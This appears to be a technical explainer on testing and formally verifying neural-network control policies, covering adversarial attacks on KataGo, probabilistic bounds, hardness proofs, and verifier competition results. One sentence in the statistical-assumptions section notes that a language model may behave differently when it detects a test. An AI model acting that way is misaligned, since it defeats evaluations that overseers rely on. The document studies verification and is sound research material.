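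| Vision transformer | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo defends better against the attack when it searches more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attack in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A failure rate measured at one search setting therefore doesn't apply to another.

During the nine rounds, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 search steps. Tests against only known attackers would have found a low failure rate. But the separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the defender's computation to reach an 81% win rate.

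*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing transformer layers with the usual kind cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. These figures come from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so they measure resistance to one existing attack, not to an adversary trained against the new network.

A trained adversary gives a lower limit on how badly an agent can do, since a better adversary may exist. Random testing gives an upper limit on the agent's average failure rate. Even together, they give no upper limit on failures against the worst opponent. This gap matters more for agents that compete with people or other software, which can look for weaknesses, than for a pendulum controller disturbed by wind. Keeping the policy secret is not a reliable defence, since the ring attack also beat other Go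 programs without any training against them, and human experts have learned to carry it out.

### Computing probabilities from a model

In probabilistic model checking, engineers write down the environment's transition probabilities, combine them with the policy and compute the probability of failure without sampling.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, computes an upper bound on the probability that a deterministic policy fails when its motors are unreliable. In their experiments, each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the state space into boxes and splits them until it can prove that the network chooses the same action everywhere in each box. For each box, it then computes one box that contains every possible next state under normal execution and another that does the same for the fault. The result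 is a finite Markov decision process, and a standard program finds its highest probability of failure. This is an upper bound on the true probability because the boxes include every real trajectory and possibly some impossible ones.

Bacci and Parker obtained bounds for a pendulum over seven steps, and in some regions the bound was zero. The model had up to 225,000 states, and the calculation took about 50 minutes. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, which was modelled with four state variables, seven steps took about 30 minutes.

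Gross and Spieker start from an environment that already has a finite number of states. Their program begins at the initial state and follows every action to which the policy gives a positive probability. For each possible next state s', it computes

P(s'|s) = Σ T(s'|s, a) · π(a|s), summed over the actions a

If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain cell with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to that cell. The program uses only the network's action probabilities, so the number of layers doesn't matter. The property doesn't need a time limit either. But the policy must have no memory, and the number of reachable states can grow quickly. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, the model had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. Finding that the agent had an 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps took 22 minutes.

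Both methods depend on the probabilities that engineers supply. Suppose a pendulum falls only if its motor misfires at four particular steps in a row. If the motor has a 20% chance of misfiring at each step, the pendulum falls in 0.2^4 = 0.16% of runs. If the true chance is 30%, it falls in 0.81% of runs, five times as often. The model also treats the misfires as independent. If a worn motor instead keeps misfiring for the rest of the run once it has misfired, the pendulum falls in 20% of runs. The calculation would be correct in all three cases, given its assumptions. Engineers who estimate the fault rate from past data also reintroduce the sampling assumptions that the method seemed to avoid.

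### Bounds for nearby distributions

Engineers can ask for a bound that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution, instead of assuming that test and use share one distribution. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0.05 if every gust becomes 0.05 metres per second stronger, but also if one gust in 1,000 becomes 50 metres per second stronger and the rest stay the same. Distributions within a small distance can therefore still include rare and violent events.

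Suppose that a cost changes by at most L times any change in the disturbance. Its average under any distribution within distance ρ is then at most the original average plus ρL. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, combine this fact with PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns the average performance of controllers drawn at random from a distribution Q. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) With confidence 1−δ over n test disturbances, and for every distribution within ρ,

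average cost in use ≤ average test cost + ρ·E[L] + √( 2·E[σ²]·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n−1) )

E denotes an average over Q, and σ limits how widely each controller's cost varies. P is a distribution over controllers that the engineers fix before seeing any data, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. This term accounts for choosing controllers with the same data that the bound uses. With 1,000 samples, σ = 1 and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.14 if Q equals P and 0.24 if KL(Q‖P) is 20.

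The bound still requires independent samples from the training distribution. It replaces the assumption of identical distributions with an assumption about ρ, and it applies to a controller drawn at random from Q, not to one an engineer chooses. Herceg and Antunes give a practical algorithm only for linear systems with a known model.

Herceg and Antunes tested the robust bound on a two-variable linear system over ten steps, shifting the average disturbance after training. For every number of training samples, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was lower than the actual cost, while the robust bound with ρ = 0.08 remained valid. The robust controllers also performed better under the shift. But the researchers deliberately chose a shift within the permitted distance, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without showing that an engineer would know which ρ to choose.

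The added term ρL can be large for a claim about safety. Failure is a yes-or-no event that a tiny change in the disturbance can flip, so it has no finite L. Engineers can replace it with a score that equals 1 when the pole reaches the unsafe set and falls linearly to 0 when the pole stays 0.1 radians away. If the greatest lean changes by at most twice any change in the disturbance, then L = 20. A distance ρ of only 0.01 then adds 0.2 to the bound, raising it from 0.3% to 20.3%. More tests don't reduce this addition, because ρL doesn't depend on n. Only a less sensitive controller or a smaller ρ would reduce it.

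Gahlawat and colleagues try to guarantee a bound on the distance between the real and predicted state distributions instead of guessing it. They add a second controller that continually corrects for differences between the real system and its model, which keeps the two distributions within a computed Wasserstein distance of each other. The guarantee applies only to systems that follow a certain kind of stochastic differential equation. Because the added controller changes the closed loop, the method makes a system more predictable but does not test an existing policy.

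### Bounds for unknown disturbances

Another approach applies the sampling assumption only to the disturbances. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know exactly how a state and a disturbance produce the next state. They don't know the distribution of the disturbances, but they have M independent samples from it.

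A computer then searches for a function h that is positive only inside the safe set and can't fall too fast in one step under any sampled disturbance. The states where h is positive form a certified region. If h has m adjustable coefficients and depends on them linearly, and

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

then with confidence 1−δ, the system stays in the certified region for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)^k, from any start in that region. For ε = 1%, 99.9% confidence and 15 coefficients, this takes 4,382 samples. A more general version, which doesn't need h to be linear in its coefficients, would take about 66,000 and covers only one step from one chosen state.

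The guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. With ε = 1%, it is about 95% for five steps but only 60.5% for 50. Keeping it at 95% for 50 steps would require lowering ε to about 0.1%, which takes about 43,000 samples. A smaller ε also requires more computation. In a two-variable example, the search took 3.5 seconds for ε = 50% and almost eight minutes for ε = 1%.

In return, the method can certify more states than a worst-case method, which allows for every possible disturbance. In the same example, it certified 65% of the safe set at ε = 1%, compared with 45% for the worst-case method. For a model of a jet engine, however, Wu, Wagner and colleagues found no certified region even at ε = 99%. A second method, which limits the average change in h instead of its change under every sample, gave useful bounds for the engine, but only for one step at a time.

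All these results assume that each disturbance is independent of the one before. Real gusts tend to last for a while, and a policy that can recover from one strong gust may fall after five in a row.

### What engineers can check

Engineers can meet some of these assumptions by following and recording careful procedures, and an outsider can check the records. They can draw fresh random conditions for each simulated run, confirm that the deployed network has the same weights as the tested one, hold back a set of test runs until they have chosen the final policy, and use the same rule for picking actions in testing and deployment.

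Engineers can test other assumptions only partly. They can compare simulated and real trajectories, look for patterns in successive disturbances and watch for changes after deployment. These checks work best for common conditions. If a dangerous condition used to occur in one run in 10,000 and now occurs in one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. In those runs, the agent will encounter the condition about three times on average.

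Checking ρ is harder still because, without further assumptions about the distributions, the error in a Wasserstein distance estimated from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. The ten-step example of Herceg and Antunes has 22 dimensions, so halving the error could take about four million (2^22) times as many samples. In practice, engineers are likely to choose ρ by judgement.

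Nasir and Zenati's criticism of statistical assumptions is strongest when the assumptions concern conditions that nobody has sampled. Engineers have to trust that the simulator is accurate in rare states, that next year's environment will stay within the chosen distance of this year's, and that no opponent will find a weakness that earlier opponents missed. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case even a large, carefully drawn sample of test runs would not show how it behaves outside tests.

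## Why is exact verification of a neural policy so hard to compute?

Sampling doesn't show what a policy does in untested states, whereas an exact verifier has to cover every state. Its simplest task is the step-wise check, which determines whether any input in a given box makes the network choose a forbidden action. Even the pendulum's small starting box holds infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't try each one and has to use the network's structure.

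### On/off patterns

Many policy networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, each unit outputs either z or 0, so the network becomes a linear function. The statement "the forbidden action gets the highest score" then becomes a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can find an input in the box that satisfies them all, or show that there is none, in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

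A network with n units has up to 2^n on/off patterns. Bacci and Parker's pendulum policy has two hidden layers of 64 units each, so it has up to 2^128 patterns, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Checking them all with one linear program per pattern, at a billion programs per second, would take about 10^22 years.

Most of these patterns can't occur when the network has few inputs. With the pendulum's two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. Within each region, the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines, so the two layers together produce at most 2,081², or about 4.3 million, regions. In general, one layer of n units with d inputs produces at most

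Σ C(n,i), summed over i from 0 to d

regions, which grows roughly like n^d. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, a verifier can therefore check every region in polynomial time. But d is in the exponent, and with 64 inputs a single layer of 64 units can already produce all 2^64 patterns.

### How a network can encode a logical formula

A problem is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and such an algorithm for one could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time.

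In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that finding an unsafe input to a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired mistakes in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input itself as evidence, since a computer can run the network on it and check the output. But an input consists of real numbers, and they hadn't shown that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which units are on and which are off, which takes one bit per unit and can be checked with a linear program. Their argument also implies that if an unsafe input exists, there is one that can be written with a reasonable number of digits.

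The other half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

The difficulty is that inputs can also take values in between. Katz and colleagues added a small group of units that was supposed to reject any value not close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that it accepts every value from 0 to 1. Their replacement uses the distance from ½, which two ReLUs can compute:

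|x − ½| = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)

For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance equals ½ only at 0 and 1. One more ReLU per clause computes a penalty, ReLU(1 − t), where t adds up the clause's three terms: a variable counts as x, and a negated variable as 1 − x. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if every term is false and 0 otherwise. The network's output is

y = (sum of the distances from ½) − (sum of the penalties)

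With n variables, y can never exceed n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D) gives a network with 11 ReLUs and a target output of y = 2. Setting A to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies all three clauses and gives y = 2. Setting all four variables to 0 makes the first clause false, so y = 1. Setting A to 0.5 and the rest to 0 also gives y = 1, because the distances and the first clause each lower the output by 0.5. If y is the score of a forbidden action and the only other action always scores 2, deciding whether the forbidden action can match that score also decides whether the formula has a solution.

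This network has only one hidden layer and one output, so shallow networks are no easier in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when all weights and constants take only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. These problems are hard because the number of inputs and units grows with the formula. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes polynomial time.

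### Measuring the unsafe region

One unsafe input disproves a safety claim, but engineers may also want to know what share of the inputs in the box is unsafe. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3SAT formula.

A small change to the network above shows why. Extra ReLUs first round each input to 0 if it is below ½ and to 1 if it is above, except in a thin strip where the rounded value climbs from 0 to 1. With three variables, this divides the cube of inputs into eight smaller cubes, one for each choice of true and false. The network then takes the forbidden action exactly when the rounded inputs satisfy every clause. If five of the eight choices satisfy the formula, the unsafe region fills about five eighths of the cube, with a small error from the strips. We can make the strips thin enough that this error never changes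 the count. Anyone who can compute the unsafe share can therefore count the formula's solutions.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, if every clause in a Boolean formula has only two terms, a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, but counting the solutions is still #P-hard. Methods that enumerate all the unsafe regions therefore have to do more work than a verifier that stops at the first one.

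Estimating the share by random sampling is much easier. But if a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the unsafe region fills about 10^−30 of the cube, and random inputs will almost never land in it.

### Why the closed loop is undecidable

The discussion so far covers a single decision by the network. In a closed loop, the network acts repeatedly, and verification means determining whether the system ever enters the unsafe set, with no limit on the number of steps. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that this problem is undecidable for ReLU networks, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. This holds even when the plant, the physical system under control, only takes the network's output as its next state.

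The proof uses a counter machine, a simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers. Its program is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is already zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line is "stop". Such a machine can still carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

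The state of the closed loop consists of three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. The network has to turn each state into the next one. It first needs to detect the current line, and one way to do so is

a = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

When p and k are whole numbers, a is 1 if p = k and 0 otherwise. If line k adds 1 to the first counter, the network adds a to both that counter and p. To subtract 1 from counter c, it computes ReLU(c − a), which never falls below zero. For a jump, ReLU(a − c) is 1 only if the machine is on line k and counter c is zero, and the network uses this value to change p to the new line. The network runs the parts for all lines in parallel, but only the part for the current line changes p or a counter.

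Consider this program, which starts at line 0 with both counters at zero:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: if the first counter is zero, go to line 3.
- Line 2: if the second counter is zero, go to line 0.
- Line 3: stop.

The closed loop passes through the states (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. The first counter keeps growing, and the program never reaches line 3, so the closed loop is safe if we define the unsafe set as all states with p = 3. We can see that by reading four lines, but a verifier that could decide whether every such closed loop is safe could also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

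Schilling and Zimmermann prove undecidability using only one starting state and a network with three inputs and six hidden layers. A verifier can check a single decision by a network with that many inputs and layers in polynomial time, so the undecidability comes entirely from repeating the decision without limit.

The counters in this proof can grow forever, but a real controller stores its state in a fixed number of bits. It has finitely many states, so in principle a computer could follow the loop until a state repeats. This is little help in practice, since three 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10^57 possible combinations of values.

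Schilling and Zimmermann show that a fixed horizon makes the problem decidable for plants that switch between a finite number of linear rules, as in some models of adaptive cruise control. A computer can check one step, then two, and so on, and it will eventually find a failure if there is one. If the system is safe, the search never ends, but it proves safety for every horizon it completes. The simplified pendulum from the first section is linear, so a 50-step claim about it is decidable when a ReLU network supplies the push. A more realistic pendulum, in which gravity depends on the sine of the angle, does not follow linear rules.

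A decidable claim can still take too long to check. Verifying 50 steps involves 50 copies of the network, so the earlier upper bound of 2,081² regions becomes 2,081^100, or about 10^332. The actual number of regions may be far smaller, but the fixed number of inputs no longer guarantees that a verifier can check every region.

### From intervals to branch and bound

Practical verifiers try to prove the property without going through every pattern. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs that produce the score of a forbidden action:

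y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The only other action always scores 2.5, so the verifier has to show that y stays below 2.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, because it treats the two units as independent. They can't both output 2 at once, since the first reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1.

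Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout its range. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, so the bound improves from 4 to 3, which is still too high. In deeper networks, linear bound propagation carries such expressions through the layers, using lines below each ReLU as well as above it. Its running time grows only polynomially with network size, but the result may be "unknown".

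Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem. The verifier picks a ReLU and considers separately what happens when it is off and when it is on:

- First unit off: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2. This case is proved.
- First unit on: y = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Relaxing the remaining ReLU gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3, so the verifier has to split again.
- First unit on, second off: y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
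- Both units on: y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The forbidden action can never score more than 2, so the property holds. The verifier needed three final cases instead of four because it didn't have to split the second unit when the first was off. In a large network, cutting off a branch early can save an enormous number of cases. In the worst case, the verifier still has to split every unit and check 2^n cases.

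### When the worst case does not occur

NP-completeness means that some problems are hard for every known algorithm, but it doesn't determine how long a typical policy takes to verify. In a small box of inputs, many units are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier never has to split them. In the example above, if x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum can be negative. Both units are then on, y equals 2x₁, and linear bounds give the exact answer without splitting.

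How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its outputs as well as on what those outputs are. For example, a program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have fewer stable units without changing its outputs.

Some network designs avoid the exponential search. A two-level lattice network divides a set of linear functions into groups, takes the smallest value in each group, and outputs the largest of these. Its output exceeds a limit only if every function in at least one group exceeds it, so a verifier can check for violations with one linear program per group. Checking whether the output can fall below a limit is harder, but takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

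### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits per instance were short, at 20 seconds for one set of sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for several sets of image classifiers and 116 seconds for aircraft collision avoidance. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the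 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. It solved 92% of the instances that remain after excluding the 1,080 for sentence classifiers, which are small networks.

| Benchmark | What the tool checks | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
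| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench | Output limits of two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification with altered pixels | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification with altered pixels | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
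| Relusplitter | Properties of networks rewritten to be harder | 13,000 to 625,000 | 220 | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification with altered pixels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| ViT | Image classification by small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network in the table, where some properties let only a single pixel vary, but just over 60% of instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple linear bounds could already verify, so the percentages for these benchmarks understate how often a tool would succeed on ordinary images.

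One benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns random 3SAT formulas into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and the benchmark's designer knows in advance which ones have solutions. Three tools solved all 100 instances. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take far too long, but random formulas of this size have enough structure for a good search to avoid that. PyRAT, which came third overall, found solutions to all 50 formulas that have one, but proved that no solution exists for only 9 of the other 50.

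The competition also revealed errors in supposedly sound tools. Each of the 50 instances in the 2025 SoundnessBench has an unsafe input that is hard to find, and NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 instances as safe, while CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found an unsafe input for all 50, but its own team had designed the benchmark. Because of rounding, some inputs also violated a property on one machine but not on another. A deterministic guarantee therefore depends on the correctness of the verifier's code and on how closely its arithmetic matches that of the deployed network.

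Some entries were not deterministic. NNV, another tool, includes a conformal prediction method for large networks. It reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as safe, far more than any other tool. The organisers counted 19 of those verdicts as wrong when they allowed a rounding error of one millionth in checking unsafe inputs.

The 2026 competition expanded to 13 tools and 3,618 instances, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. A deliberately simple tool came ninth. It searches for an unsafe input, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither gives an answer.

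A 2026 benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify shows where verification still takes exponential time. In tests run to prepare the benchmark, the tool α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one wide network, it ran out of time on 14.3%. It proved that this network classifies 60.3% of the test images correctly despite small changes to the pixels, but because of the unfinished cases, the true figure could be as high as 74.6%.

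Control policies tend to have fewer inputs than image classifiers, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 338 instances in the four control-related benchmarks (ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300 activation patterns, but only five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check and the checks on others never finished. By 2025, three tools could each solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds per instance. For single decisions by networks of this size, Nasir and Zenati's criticism that verification takes too much computation is out of date.

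These benchmarks don't require a tool to follow the closed loop over many steps. For ACAS Xu, the tool checks which turn the network advises in a given set of situations, but not whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks include the system's dynamics, but only for one step at a time. For these two, the tool checks properties of a certificate, a function that extends a one-step check to later steps, and somebody has to find that function before the verifier can start. LSNC-ReLU also replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network's approximation.

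## How far do current tools get with an agent acting in its environment?

To prove that an agent stays safe for 50 steps, a verifier has to follow every trajectory from the starting set at once. Reachability analysis does this by working with sets of states instead of single states. The verifier encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box, and then repeats two calculations:

1. Bound the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in the shape, usually with bound propagation.
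2. Find a new shape that contains every state the environment could produce from those states and actions.

If none of the shapes touches the unsafe set, the agent is safe for as many steps as the verifier has completed. The method is sound because each shape contains the true reachable set. It is not complete, because a shape may also contain states the agent can never reach, and the proof fails if one of those is unsafe. When the environment follows a differential equation, the verifier must also enclose the states the system passes through between decisions.

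The policy u = −20θ − 6ω, which brings the simplified pendulum from the first section to rest, is a good test case. Suppose the angle θ and the velocity ω both start within 0.01 of zero. The push u then lies between −0.26 and 0.26. The update rules are θ' = θ + 0.1ω and ω' = ω + θ + 0.1u, so the new angle is within 0.011 of upright and the new velocity is within 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.026 = 0.046 of zero. These ranges keep growing, and after eight steps the range for the angle extends past the unsafe lean of 0.2.

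In reality, the pole never leans more than 0.011. The calculation goes wrong because it treats the push as independent of the state. It allows for a pole that leans right and moves right while the policy pushes it right at full strength, which never happens. Putting the policy's formula into the update rule removes this error and gives ω' = −θ + 0.4ω. But boxes computed from the new rule still grow and pass 0.2 after 24 steps.

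### The wrapping effect

The remaining growth comes from the shape of the boxes. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the starting set is a square centred there with sides of length 1. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner. The smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The verifier keeps only this box, so at the next step it rotates the whole box, including the four corners that no trajectory can reach, and encloses the result in a box with sides of length 2.

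The side grows by a factor of √2 per step. The true set never grows, so after 20 steps the side is 2^10 = 1,024 times too long and the area is about a million times too large. This growing error, called the wrapping effect, does not depend on the neural network, and a perfect bound on the policy's output would not prevent it.

A zonotope avoids the problem for rotations and other linear updates. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, and contains every point

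c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ, with each a between −1 and 1

The square is a zonotope with two vectors, one horizontal and one vertical, each of length ½. The verifier can rotate the square exactly by rotating these two vectors. A zonotope can also represent the pendulum's possible states exactly under u = −20θ − 6ω, so the verifier finds the true maximum lean of 0.011.

ReLUs and sines are not linear, so the verifier replaces each with a linear function and adds a vector to cover the error. The list of vectors grows at every step until the verifier has to merge some into a simpler shape, which brings back some wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products such as a₁a₂, so they can fit curved sets more closely.

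A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for everything that the polynomial misses. For example, when θ lies within 0.2 of zero,

sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + r

where r is smaller than 0.000003. The polynomial keeps track of how each state depends on the start, so only the small interval suffers from wrapping. In exchange, the verifier has to handle more terms: a polynomial of degree 3 in twelve variables can have 455.

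*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four current tools that combine these shapes in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both use Taylor models for the environment. For the network, JuliaReach uses zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds from the same family of methods as α,β-CROWN, which won the single-decision competition. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces.

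### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also divide the starting set and analyse each piece separately. In a smaller piece, more ReLUs stay either on or off throughout, and a smooth curve lies closer to its linear approximation. Halving the width of a piece cuts the error of that approximation to about a quarter.

However, splitting does little to counter wrapping. In the rotation example, halving the side of the square offsets only two steps of growth. To keep every box smaller than the original square for 20 steps, the verifier would have to divide each side into 1,024 pieces, producing more than a million smaller squares.

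The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Ten pieces per axis gives 100 pieces for two variables and 10^12 for twelve, so tools split only the axes that matter most. The choice of shape also affects how much splitting they need. In a two-variable pendulum benchmark, the tool NNV divided the starting set into 35 × 40 = 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach proved the same claim with 12 pieces in 11 seconds (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

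In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) used splitting on a large scale to study ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the single-decision competition. They asked whether an aircraft that follows its advice avoids a collision. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and that the other aircraft flies straight. The controller gives new advice every second for up to 20 seconds.

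Because this controller chooses among five turn rates, a box can contain some states where it advises left and others where it advises right, and the verifier then has to follow both. In the worst case, five choices at each of 20 steps lead to about 10^14 branches. Clavière and colleagues kept at most five boxes at a time by merging the closest ones that shared the same turn, which made the enclosure looser.

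They began with 198,764 small boxes, covering every position and heading at which the other aircraft could come into sensor range. When a proof failed, they split the box into eight by halving it along three axes and tried again, up to twice. After 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting set. For the remaining 9.7%, the result was "unknown", so these starts may or may not lead to collisions. The proved share fell to about 75% when the other aircraft approached from ahead and to one side, and those cases also took the most time.

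### The closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. The organisers don't rank the tools, but since 2023 they have run them all on the same hardware. The networks in the 2026 edition's 12 benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for only two of the benchmarks, a spacecraft docking task and a robot navigation task. Most of the other networks learned to imitate an existing controller. The results are still relevant to reinforcement learning because a verifier analyzes only the trained network.

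The table shows how long three of the tools took in 2026 to prove that the controller meets its specification.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4 s | 0.6 s | 4 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
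| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | unknown |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, for a smaller starting set | unknown | no result |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA proved in about half a minute that a twelve-variable quadrotor climbs to the right altitude and stays there, but it could not reach a verdict on a four-variable double pendulum. CROWN-Reach proved both, although it took a hundred times as long as CORA on the quadrotor and divided the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, with a trillionth of the original volume.

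The two navigation networks have the same design, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. Each must steer a robot to a goal within six seconds while avoiding an obstacle. The first learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second learned from whole sets of states, which was meant to make it more robust. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640.

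In the docking task, a small spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Its motion is linear, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The margin is also very small, since at the closest corner of the starting set the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396. Even a slightly loose enclosure of its possible states therefore crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays below the limit after the tool's developers halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a quarter of the original starting set.

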